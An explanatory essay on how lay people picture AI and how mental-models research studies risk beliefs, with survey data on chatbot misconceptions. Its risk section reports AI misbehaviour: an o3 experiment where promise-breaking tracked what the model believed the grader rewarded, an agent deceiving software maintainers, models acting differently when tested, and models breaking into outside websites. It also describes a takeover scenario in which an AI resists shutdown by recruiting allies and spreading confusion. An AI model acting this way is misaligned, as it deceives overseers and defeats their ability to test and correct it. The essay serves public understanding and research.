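# Lay mental models of AI and of how it could become dangerous

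## What a mental model is and what experts mean by dangerous AI

People with no professional training in AI still have a working idea of what it is, who controls it and how it could do harm. Psychologists call such ideas mental models. These models matter because they affect which warnings sound credible and which remedies sound sensible. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, for example, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked members of the public whether reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. One person who disagreed said that people program AI, and added, "It will only do as programed."

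Those six words rest on a fairly complete picture of a machine, in which a programmer decides what the machine should do and writes instructions, which the machine carries out. Everything it does therefore results from something a person wrote, and if it does harm, the programmer either made a mistake or meant harm. In this picture, the idea of an AI system working against its own makers hardly makes sense, and the obvious precaution is to employ careful and decent programmers. The picture is roughly right for a payroll program or a washing machine, but whether it fits a chatbot depends on how developers make one.

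### Pictures, feelings and facts

A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves and why, which they use to predict what it will do and decide how to act. For example, some people think a home thermostat works like a tap, so they turn it far up to warm a cold room faster. Others think it works like a switch that keeps the heating on until the room reaches the set temperature, so they see no point in turning it past the temperature they want. Both groups want a warm room, but they act differently because they have different beliefs about how the thermostat works.

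Worry about AI is an attitude, and people who share it can hold very different models. Of two people who tick "very worried" on a questionnaire, one may imagine an employer replacing the staff and the other a system that resists correction, and they would probably vote for different laws. Calm people differ too. The commenter is calm because they believe programmers are in charge, while someone else may be calm because they expect the technology to stall. News that an AI system had done something nobody programmed ought to worry the commenter but might not affect the other person.

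Knowing a fact is also different from having a mental model. A person can know that OpenAI makes ChatGPT, or that chatbots train on text from the internet, and conclude nothing from it. The fact becomes part of a mental model once the person starts to reason from it. The commenter is partly right that people program AI, but wrong to say "only".

### How developers make a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units with adjustable connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a "weight". At the start the weights are more or less random, so the network produces gibberish.

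In the first stage of training, the network practises predicting text. Developers collect an enormous quantity of text, and their software feeds the network one passage at a time. The network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word). The software compares these probabilities with the word that came next and adjusts the weights slightly, so that the correct word would have received a higher probability. The error is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct word, which is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The network learns the rules of grammar and the capital of France because they help it predict the next word, without anyone entering them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, reports that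 this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The result can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, since a natural way to continue a question is with more questions. So developers train it further with rewards. In one method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the network's answers, and the software adjusts the weights to make the kind of answers they prefer more likely. In another, the network attempts tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests, and the software strengthens whatever led to success. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. Then they build the network into a product with a chat window, filters and web access, and often add software that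 lets it plan and take actions over many steps. A system with this added software is called an agent.

Programmers write plenty of code, including the training software, the filters and the chat window, and they choose the data and the rewards, but they do not write the AI's behaviour. The finished network has a great many weights, and no line of instructions that a programmer could look up to learn why it gave a particular answer. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes modern AI as "grown more than designed" (quoted in The AI Downside, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'*, 2026). So the commenter is right that people program AI, but wrong about how much control that gives them.

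### From training to catastrophe in five links

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims other than those its makers or users intended. A system has an aim, in this behavioural sense, if it keeps steering towards some result and finds another route when something blocks the first, whether or not it experiences anything.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano helped invent training on human feedback and sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals control what happens on Earth and a person who wanted to stop them would have about as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This is an extreme case of loss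 of control, which means that people can no longer correct or stop a system that is acting against their wishes.

The reasoning that leads there has five links:

1. Developers reward what they can measure.
2. The aims that the system learns differ from the aims they intended.
3. The system has the ability and the access to act on those aims.
4. People fail to notice, or fail to correct it.
5. The harm spreads until nobody can contain it.

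Training an AI requires a score, and nobody knows how to score "really helped the customer". Developers instead train AI to score well on a substitute, such as a rater's approval or whether a program passes its tests. Christiano and Hinton both raised this problem in Toronto. Hinton said of AI that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". As early as 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described how a badly specified reward led an agent to put collecting reward above other measures of success.

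Even a good reward does not determine which aim a system learns, because very different aims can earn the same score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin and learned to run to the right instead. The paper focuses on another aim, winning the approval of the grader (the automated process that scores a model's output), which would earn high scores almost anywhere. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for its approval behaves identically to one that aims for what the developers want, so no one can tell them apart by watching them.

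To separate the two, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that forced them to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. They ran this experiment on two versions of OpenAI's o3, one from late in its training and one from earlier.

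| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, as one would expect if further training had taught the model to go by what the grader rewards. The training run included no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied from one test to another, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a chatbot on sale today would break a promise. But the learned aim did drift away from the intended one in a real company's model, although nobody had set out to cause this.

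An AI system with an unintended goal can do only limited damage if all it can do is write text for someone to read. But Pachocki describes models that operate computers, work with people and with one another, and carry out research projects. Field reports that Christiano, in Toronto, gave the example of an agent in a safety evaluation that set out to deceive the human maintainers of some software because they were in its way.

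Correction can fail because the people in charge do not see the problem. Christiano said in a later lecture, covered by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, that systems can become aware of a test and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. A clean test result may then be weak evidence of how a system will behave after release. Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but according to The AI Downside, Pachocki concedes that this method's reliability is "progressively diminishing". People who do see the problem may still not act on it. A company may reason that if it stops, a competitor will carry on, and governments can reason the same way about rival countries. Christiano thinks the industry's brakes may already be too weak.

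The last step in the argument is why the result could be a catastrophe rather than an expensive incident. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, argues that once AI systems can do all of AI research, each improvement yields better researchers to make the next one. Capabilities might then increase rapidly within months, while making the systems safe gets harder. A very capable system could also manipulate the people trying to stop it. In the lecture that Gibbs covered, Christiano described a system recruiting human allies, turning people with conflicting goals against each other and spreading confusion while a government tried to shut it down. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover. Even if no one died, he thinks, a takeover would end human self-determination.

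### Misuse, job loss and other harms

None of this requires anyone to intend harm, which distinguishes misalignment from misuse. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, and the user is deliberately causing harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly classifies cyberattacks, manipulation and help with biological weapons as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. Ordinary errors, such as a chatbot inventing a court case, are also malfunctions, but they need not come from the system pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend.

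Job loss belongs to another group, which the same review calls systemic risks. For example, an employer buys a system that does an employee's work as intended, and the employee loses their job. The harm comes from widespread use by people with ordinary motives, rather than from misuse or malfunction.

The same event can be misuse or misalignment, depending on its cause. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers. If a criminal gang told it to, that is misuse. If a technician asked it to repair a fault, and it stole passwords because its training had rewarded finished repairs regardless of method, that is misalignment. Police work and rules about who may use the system could help with the first case but would do little about the second, because the technician meant no harm. The commenter's picture includes the first case, since a bad person can give bad instructions, but not the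 second.

Christiano warned in Toronto that in a real crisis "a person on the street" could be unable to tell whether the trouble was caused by an AI system or by a government or technology company abusing AI. A sketchy mental model would be least helpful in such a crisis.

### How far experts disagree

Christiano's estimates have changed quickly. In his statement of September 2026, he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three, and called the numbers a way of expressing subjective belief. By mid-November, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he placed the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. Wells reports that he told the Toronto audience that a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if the world builds AI as fast as it can. Hinton has called a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable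 estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). These figures are not directly comparable, because takeover and extinction are different events and the estimates cover different periods.

Other experts put the risk close to zero. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) contrasts computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe with the view of Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, that the chance is effectively zero. Field surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI and found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought that people generally overstate them. Thirty-seven percent expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their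 own, and 35% agreed that we can always just turn off a system that behaves badly.

The answers clustered into two outlooks, which Severin Field labels "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". The least worried respondents also knew the least about the concepts of AI safety research. They might worry more if they read more, but people who find the subject implausible may just as easily not bother to read about it. Only about one in ten of the people he invited replied, and the survey predates the events of 2026.

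Those events have not ended the argument either. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in internal security tests had broken into outside websites, *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) laid out two readings: the companies had run their tests carelessly, or their models were close to slipping out of control. These readings overlap, because careless testing is one way people give a system access it should not have and then fail to stop it.

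Some of the spread in the estimates comes from multiplying probabilities, which turns moderate disagreements about each link into a large disagreement about the outcome. The chance of the whole chain is the product of the chances of each link, given the links before it. In a made-up example with five links, someone who gives every link 80% arrives at about 33% for the catastrophe, while someone who gives every link 50% arrives at about 3%.

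About a third of Severin Field's experts share the lay belief that people can always switch AI off, so the chain does not by itself show that a lay person who believes this is mistaken. The chain is a standard for comparison, not a settled forecast. A researcher can check whether someone's mental model includes each link, including a system with aims that nobody wrote, and leave open how probable the person thinks the link is. Researchers who study other hazards make this kind of comparison with an influence diagram, a chart of the factors that raise or lower a risk, with arrows showing what affects what.

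## How researchers find out what people believe about a risk

Influence diagrams are the starting point of a method called the mental models approach. M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed it at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1990s because they thought agencies wrote public warnings without first studying the people they were warning. Morgan (1997), in *Public Perception, Understanding, and Values*, gave the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. An agency would ask a radiation physicist what to tell people, and a communications firm would package the answer. Nobody found out what householders already believed or what they needed to know to make a decision. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, a chapter of their book *Risk Communication* (2001), the four researchers make it a rule to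 concentrate on what people need to know but do not already know.

### From a diagram to a tested message

Researchers first diagram what experts know about the risk. They ask members of the intended audience what choices they face, then ask scientists which factors are relevant to those choices. For radon, arrows might run from the soil under a house and the cracks in its basement floor to the amount of gas indoors, and from there to lung cancer. A fan that blows the gas outside also gets an arrow, because it lowers the amount indoors. An arrow means that knowing about one factor should change a prediction about another, as Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023) explain in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*.

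In the interviews that follow, the interviewer uses the diagram as a guide to which topics to cover, but the interviewee never sees it. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) write in *Mental Models Interviews* that the aim is to get people talking while "imposing as little as possible" of anyone else's ideas and vocabulary. So the interviewer opens with "Tell me about radon" and then asks for more about whatever comes up. If the person mentions that radon comes in through the basement, the interviewer repeats that and asks them to go on. The interviewer waits until the person has nothing more to add before supplying a little information and leading them through how people come into contact with the gas and what it does to them.

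Interviews like these are hard to do well. The team first sent out engineering graduate students to record them, but within minutes most interviewees had realized that the student knew a lot about radon and were asking the questions themselves. Morgan then hired a public health nurse and trained her to interview like ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that kept a conversation going by repeating people's own statements back to them.

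The researchers then code the transcripts by comparing each statement with the diagram. They mark which factors and arrows the person mentioned, left out or got wrong, and note anything the person said that is not in the diagram. After about 20 interviews with people from one well-defined audience, hardly any new ideas turn up.

Interviews with twenty people can show that a belief exists, but not how common it is. In a study of power lines, one interviewee said that radiation leaks out of nuclear plants, travels along the wires and leaks onto people. The researchers thought this belief was a serious problem until later studies showed that few others held it. The fourth step is therefore to give a larger sample a questionnaire based on what the interviewees said. The items can be hard to write because each must use everyday language and still be precise enough that every expert would give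 the same answer.

Finally, the researchers draft a message and test it. Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluating Risk Communications*, compared three brochures about radon by having readers think aloud, solve problems and take a true-false test that let them say how unsure they were. Testing matters because even specialists are bad at predicting how readers will react. Three leading experts on risk communication wrote 14 sample texts for the US chemical industry to illustrate good and bad ways of comparing risks. When Morgan's colleagues showed these texts to several groups of Americans, the readers' judgments did not correlate with the predictions in the experts' manual.

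### What the interviews turned up

The radon study found that people believed the gas contaminates a house permanently and that nothing can be done about it. Morgan reports that about a third of Americans believed this. It is a sensible inference for someone who has heard of long-lived nuclear waste and of pesticides that linger in soil. The substances that radon decays into are short-lived, so the problem goes away once the gas stops coming in, but nobody had told people that.

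The first radon guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advised householders to measure the gas in their homes. Someone who thought radon damaged a house permanently might rationally decide not to, because a high reading would leave them with a house they could not fix and could not honestly sell without telling the buyer. The advice was correct, and a physicist checking the guide would have found no error in it. After the Carnegie Mellon team briefed the EPA, the agency published a much better second version.

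In interviews about climate change, people confused global warming with the hole in the ozone layer, so they blamed aerosol spray cans, and one suspected the space shuttle. Some took "greenhouse effect" to mean that the climate would turn hot and steamy. In a follow-up questionnaire, most of 177 well-educated people did not understand that burning fossil fuels is the main source of the extra carbon dioxide that would warm the planet. They were worried about warming but misunderstood its cause, which a poll about worry would not have detected. The questionnaire also gave later researchers a baseline. *Now What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues, 2010) reports how a similar sample answered the same questions in 2009.

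The approach is clearly good at finding such beliefs, but there is less evidence that it leads to better messages. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches in early 2014, found more than 100 papers that used the approach but only 12 that went on to design and test a message. Eight of the 12 had a control, and five assigned people to groups at random. All 12 reported some benefit, usually in knowledge, but the researchers had often written both the message and the test used to evaluate it. One of the more convincing results came from a video on sexually transmitted disease for young women. Viewers learned no more than women who received a book or brochure, so a knowledge test alone would have shown no benefit. But six months later, the women in the comparison groups were twice as likely as the viewers to have a diagnosed infection.

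### Coding a lay answer about AI

Experts have drawn influence diagrams for AI before. Barrett and Baum built one in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), combining it with fault trees, which chart the combinations of events that lead to a failure. Their model deals with AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, and they derived it from published literature. A much smaller diagram is enough to show how coding works. This one rearranges the five links from reward to catastrophe:

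```
Rewards for what developers can measure
        |
        v
An unintended aim      Ability and access      Rivalry
        |                |            |           |
        +-------+--------+            +-----+-----+
                |                           |
                v                           v
         Harmful action        Failure to notice or correct
                |                           |
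                +-------------+-------------+
                              |
                              v
                Harm that nobody can contain
```

Unlike the numbered list, the redrawn chain has two arrows from ability, because a more capable system can do more damage and is also harder to test. It also shows rivalry between companies or countries separately, rather than within the fourth link.

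We can compare the diagram with the comment from the Rethink Priorities survey that people program AI and "It will only do as programed".

| Factor | What the comment contains | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards for what developers can measure | People shape the system, but by programming it | Partly present |
| An unintended aim | The word "only" excludes it | Wrong |
| Ability and access | Nothing | Missing |
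| Rivalry | Nothing | Missing |
| Harmful action | Nothing | Missing |
| Failure to notice or correct | Nothing | Missing |
| Harm that nobody can contain | Nothing | Missing |

The one "wrong" code explains most of the "missing" codes. Someone who thinks an AI system cannot have an aim its programmers did not write has no reason to wonder whether anyone would notice such an aim. Telling this person that companies are racing each other, or that AI systems are becoming more capable, would add detail to the lower part of the diagram without fixing the break at the top. A message for them would have to begin by explaining how training differs from programming.

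The code "missing" is weak evidence of what the commenter believes, because they may have firm views about off switches that they didn't type. They may also use "programmed" loosely, to mean everything a company does to make a chatbot, in which case the code "wrong" is too harsh. An interviewer could have settled both points by asking, "You said it will only do as programmed. Can you tell me more about that?" If the commenter had answered "unless a hacker gets in", the coder would have had to add misuse, which isn't in the diagram.

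### When the experts disagree

All of this treats the experts' diagram as the standard, which critics can fairly question. Branden Johnson's *Advancing Understanding of Knowledge's Role in Lay Risk Perception* (1993) questioned the habit of treating knowledge and ignorance as opposite ends of a single scale. *Risk Perceptions* (1997), by Ann Bostrom, one of the inventors of the approach, listed many reasons experts contradict one another. Some judge a hazard by its worst outcome and others by its average loss. They also have to decide what counts as harm, which is partly a value judgment. Bostrom cited surveys in which life scientists rated nuclear power riskier than other scientists did, and university scientists rated it riskier than business consultants did.

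The problem is worse for AI because the experts disagree about which arrows belong in the diagram. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces the debate over existential risk mainly to rival causal accounts. One holds that AI is an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control, and the other that its abilities and failures go beyond what anyone can foresee. The commenter's view is a blunt version of the first. Field asked his experts to rate the statement that we can always just turn off badly behaved AIs, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. The AI safety researchers, of whom there were only about ten, averaged 1.29, and the academics averaged 2.93, close to neutral. A lay person who trusts the off switch would therefore be wrong according to a diagram drawn by the safety researchers, but unremarkable according to one drawn by the academics. Specialists in risk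 modelling have not settled the matter either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop that covered parts of loss of control, sets out open questions and expressly declines to propose a complete quantitative model of any scenario.

Bostrom replies that experts still know things that lay people are unlikely to find out, especially about causes, and that their predictions are often much more reliable as a result. This works well for some parts of the AI diagram. An expert who thinks catastrophe is impossible and one who thinks it is likely can agree that developers adjust weights with rewards rather than write a chatbot's answers line by line, so a coder can mark a lay answer on that point right or wrong. But any answer to whether people will always be able to switch off a future system is a forecast, and the accurate code for it is "agrees with some experts".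 A diagram can include both possibilities without choosing between them.

The approach also lets lay people correct the experts. If interviewees mention a factor that the diagram lacks, the researchers are supposed to add it and, if necessary, recruit a scientist who understands it. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe a study of food safety in Kenya, where experts wanted poultry carcasses dipped in disinfectant. The experts had not realised that shoppers feared the chemicals and so did not want to buy the treated carcasses.

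Researchers can also study beliefs without an expert diagram. For *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024), researchers in New Zealand asked 31 scientists, professionals with some scientific background and lay people to draw their own maps of where scientific uncertainty comes from, using sticky notes and a large sheet of paper. The scientists' maps were better organised and dealt more with formal models of risk and likelihood, while the lay maps focused more on control and safety. Because this method treats all the maps equally, it doesn't show which beliefs would lead someone into a bad decision, as the belief about permanent radon contamination did.

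### Polls, ratings and experiments

Few researchers have the time for long interviews, and most of what anyone knows about public beliefs on AI comes from quicker methods.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental models interviews | What causes what, in the person's own words | How common a belief is |
| Closed polls | How many people choose each answer, and how that changes over the years | Whether they held the view before they read the question |
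| Open survey answers | What comes to mind first, from large numbers of people | What the person believes but did not write down |
| Collected metaphors | What people compare AI to | Which features of the comparison they take literally |
| Ratings of scenarios | Which outcomes seem likelier or worse than others | Why they seem so |
| Vignette experiments | Whether changing one detail of a description changes people's answers | Whether people would have thought of that detail themselves |

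A weakness of closed questions is that respondents can learn from the wording what the researcher considers important. *Investing in a good pair of wellies* gives this limit of surveys as a reason for interviewing people about climate change. Morgan describes a poll that the EPA commissioned to find out whether it was paying attention to the right risks. The pollsters read out a long list of frightening things and asked how serious each one was. The public rated hazardous waste sites the most serious, the agency's own experts ranked them much lower, and an EPA official attributed the difference to the public's lack of information.

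A few years later, other researchers gave people seven minutes to list all the risks they could think of. In the pilot, people wrote down losing their jobs, their love lives going wrong, their children failing at school and eternal damnation. The researchers then narrowed the instructions to risks to health, safety and the environment. Even then, the results were quite unlike the poll's. Ordinary pollutants came up more often than exotic ones, by 21% to 13%, and everyone worried about AIDS. The poll had measured how alarming people found hazardous waste once someone had mentioned it, which is a real attitude but not the same as worrying about it unprompted. The pilot also shows that open questions are not neutral, because the researchers had to decide which worries counted.

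The same can happen with AI. A person who has never imagined a system resisting its makers can read "AI acting against human wishes" in a list of ten dangers, find it disturbing and tick "very concerned". The poll then records a belief that the person formed only while reading the list. Some recent studies are designed to avoid this. In the experiment behind *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people read cards about the risks of asking a chatbot for health advice, and some first read cards explaining the mechanism behind each risk. The researchers also tested what participants already knew about AI, but they left the ethics questions out of that test because those might have made people think of risks before they read the cards.

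Rating scales come from a tradition of risk research that Fischhoff helped found in the 1970s. People score a technology for risk, benefit and similar qualities, a method that *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) applies to AI. In fields from gene technology to nuclear energy, people tend to rate a technology as safer when they also rate it as more useful. This pattern suggests that a risk score partly reflects how much someone likes the technology, which makes it a poor guide to what they think would cause the harm.

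Researchers can also combine methods by basing closed questions on what people have said in interviews. Field took his nine statements from 42 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, had asked AI experts to respond to arguments for existential risk. He used the chatbot Claude to pull out the experts' main objections. Gates's interviewees and Field's respondents were all experts, however, and lay people might have raised other objections.

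### How far studies of AI have gone

No study seems to have applied the whole procedure, from expert diagram to tested message, to AI catastrophe. The closest ones either leave out the later steps or deal with other harms.

A team in Singapore that included Tong Jee Goh did the first half for self-driving cars in *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models*. They held seven group discussions with drivers, non-drivers and developers, and compared their mental models. All three groups expected benefits from self-driving transport services, but they differed over the technological and social risks. The team could not tell from seven discussions how common each belief is. Group discussions also lack the main safeguard of the interviews, because each participant hears everyone else's ideas.

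The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, went furthest. FrameWorks Institute (2021) compared specialists' account of AI with the public's unspoken assumptions about it. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (2021) describes five common ways of thinking that get in the way of understanding, and traces them partly to science fiction about robots taking over and partly to deeper assumptions about intelligence and humanity. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports tests of messages on 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024, using short interviews, group discussions and survey experiments. This work covers nearly every step of the mental models approach, but its subject was AI's effects on society, and it treated the idea of robots taking over as an obstacle to thinking about those effects. The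 project also aimed to help advocates win support for social change, whereas the mental models approach aims to help people make their own decisions.

Researchers have tested messages about AI catastrophe without first taking the earlier steps. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed attendees about existential risk from AI before and after a book talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026. A survey like this can show that an audience's views changed, but not which belief changed or whether the speakers addressed the belief that had kept people calm. To find that out, researchers would have to interview about 20 people who are not AI specialists beforehand, prompting them with "Tell me about AI" and not answering their questions.

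## How people think a chatbot works

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults in the United States what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. The institute published its full dataset, from which Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, took the complete split:

| What the chatbot is doing | Share who chose it |
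| --- | --- |
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person in the background writes | 6% |

The pollsters counted only the second answer as correct. Most people knew what a chatbot is for (86% said that it writes and answers questions with text), but 42% had never used one, so some of them were probably guessing how it works. Regular users did no better, though, with 27% choosing prediction. The four shares add up to 100%, with no share for "don't know", so the 45% may include many people who had no idea how a chatbot works until the pollsters gave them options.

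The survey also asked how AI learns to write. Thirty-nine percent chose the best answer, that it read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote down rules for it and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. That last answer has some basis, because people judge a great many answers in the later stages of training.

### Databases and scripts

Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database will expect it to give the same answer whenever they ask the same question, and no answer when it has no entry. They will take a wrong answer to mean that somebody entered a wrong record, which somebody can correct. They have no reason to expect a fluent account of a court case that never happened, because databases don't fill their own gaps. A database also contains nothing that could pursue an aim, so a warning about misalignment may sound absurd to them.

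People can easily think of a chatbot as a kind of search engine. They type a question into a box and get an answer, as they have done with search engines for decades. Searching for information is also a top use of chatbots, according to Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 5,119 American adults in February.

The picture is also partly right, since many chatbots now search the web. When one does, software sends a query, collects text from the pages that come back and adds it to the network's input. The network still writes its answer a fragment at a time, as it would without the pages, and it can misstate what is on a page or repeat the page's errors.

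Chatbots with web access are still unreliable as reference works. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports a finding by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, that the rate at which chatbots spread false information had doubled in a year. During that year, developers gave chatbots web access and also made them decline fewer questions, so the doubling doesn't measure the effect of search alone. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots on breaking news, in which accuracy differed substantially between regions of the world and fell sharply when the prompts were imperfect.

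Mishra worries that people who think of a chatbot as a database will trust it too much. That is plausible, but the survey doesn't show it, and the public as a whole isn't especially trusting. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans that spring how much they trusted AI to provide accurate information, 47% said a great deal or a fair amount and 45% said not much or not at all. People rate AI higher on factual knowledge than on creativity. In a later YouGov survey, which Opinion Today's *Opinion Weekend* (2026) summarises, 44% thought AI was better than humans at questions that need factual knowledge and 18% thought it was worse. For questions that need creativity, 25% thought it was better and 37% thought it was worse. Someone who thinks of AI as a database would answer that way, but so would someone who thinks of it as a clever calculator.

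The script picture leads to narrower expectations. People who think an employee wrote every reply in advance would expect the chatbot to say only what the company approved. They would blame an offensive reply on someone's bad joke or bad judgment, and expect deleting the line to fix the problem. People have met machines like this, since ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, worked from rules and stock phrases, as do many telephone menus. The 6% who imagine a person typing would expect ordinary human understanding and someone they could complain to.

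### What "predicts words" leaves out

A chatbot trained with rewards still gives every possible next fragment a probability, then software picks one and the process repeats. The 28% are right in that sense, but the rewards change what the probabilities mean.

Suppose that when people online ask whether their business plan is any good, 30% of the replies begin with "Yes". After its first stage of training, a network would give "Yes" a probability of about 30%. If raters then prefer encouraging replies, the software adjusts the weights until "Yes" gets, say, 80%. The network still assigns a probability to each possible next word, but the 80% now reflects which replies scored well with raters, rather than predicting what a person would write.

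Calling a chatbot a word predictor is accurate but incomplete, like describing a chess program as something that moves one piece at a time, which doesn't tell you that it will win. Someone with only this picture will correctly expect plausible sentences that may be false, but would not have foreseen that OpenAI's o3 would keep or break a promise largely according to what it believed the grader rewarded. To anticipate that, a person needs to know that training favours whatever scores well, which the survey's "correct" answer leaves out. A better answer option for the next poll might be that a chatbot writes a piece of a word at a time, and that its training strengthened whatever earned high scores.

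### Feeling informed and being informed

Many people are confident that they understand AI. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a Rutgers-led online survey of 5,154 American adults in the summer of 2026, in which 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and on average they got 48% right. Among people who use AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%.

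A score of 48% is close to what guessing would produce if people had only two options, but in the first round of the project they could also answer "not sure". That answer lowered the score as much as a false belief did, even though someone who is unsure needs a quite different explanation from someone who is mistaken.

The first round also shows how hard it is to infer a mental model from a test score. It used eight statements, three true and five false. Rutgers' *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* reports that 27% of people got two or fewer right, 51% got three or four, and 23% got five or more, which put them in the "high knowledge" group. A person who rejected all eight statements without reading them would have landed in that top group. Someone who accepted all eight would have scored three and counted as moderately knowledgeable. The results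 are decent evidence that people feel better informed than they are. To find out what people believe, a researcher would need their answers to each statement, because only a particular mistake, such as accepting that programmers write the replies, suggests a particular mental model.

Questions about jargon have a similar problem. The Searchlight survey asked what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", and 51% knew that it means making things up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions have overwhelmed it. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, but someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a book may never have come across the term.

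### Calculators, brains and dogs

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They surveyed about 1,000 people a month in 12 of the months from May 2023 to August 2024. Participants completed a sentence beginning "AI is like" and gave a reason. The researchers told them that they wanted to know how people think about AI, not whether their answers were accurate. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so the researchers disabled copying and pasting and threw out 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, which left 11,790 metaphors.

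To group the metaphors, the researchers used software to turn each one into a list of 768 numbers, so that metaphors with similar meanings got similar numbers. A clustering program then sorted about 80% of the metaphors into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 groups. For example, they combined a cluster about stringing ideas together with one about a chef combining ingredients, and named the result "synthesizer". The software then added each remaining metaphor to a group if it was close enough to the group's centre.

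The most common comparisons were with a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Comparisons with a god made up 1%, and those with a thief 0.5%. Search engines and libraries together made up about 14%, far below the 45% who picked the database in the Searchlight survey, and none of the 20 groups compared AI to a script. One question was about chatbots and the other about AI in general. Still, the gap suggests that many people accept the database comparison when a poll offers it but would not think of it themselves.

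People who think of AI as a tool expect it to do nothing until someone uses it, and expect the result to depend on that person's skill. One participant compared AI to a car engine because "the more you put into it the more you get out of it". People with this view would blame a poor result on a careless user and a terrible one on a malicious user, but it doesn't account for an agent that chooses its own next step.

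About 27% of the metaphors are brains, assistants, children, teachers or friends, which lead people to expect something like a mind. A mind understands the question and has reasons for its answer, so a friend who gives bad advice has misunderstood or doesn't care. People who think this way can easily imagine a system wanting something that nobody told it to want. They may also expect it to be loyal or spiteful, though a system need not be either to want something.

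People sometimes describe chatbots in human terms only because they lack other words. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* found that interviewees in the United States and India had no clear words for how a chatbot processes information, so they used human ones like "thinking" and "reading". People also say that a car doesn't want to start, without believing that it has desires. An interviewer would have to ask what people expect the chatbot to do next before concluding that they think it has a mind.

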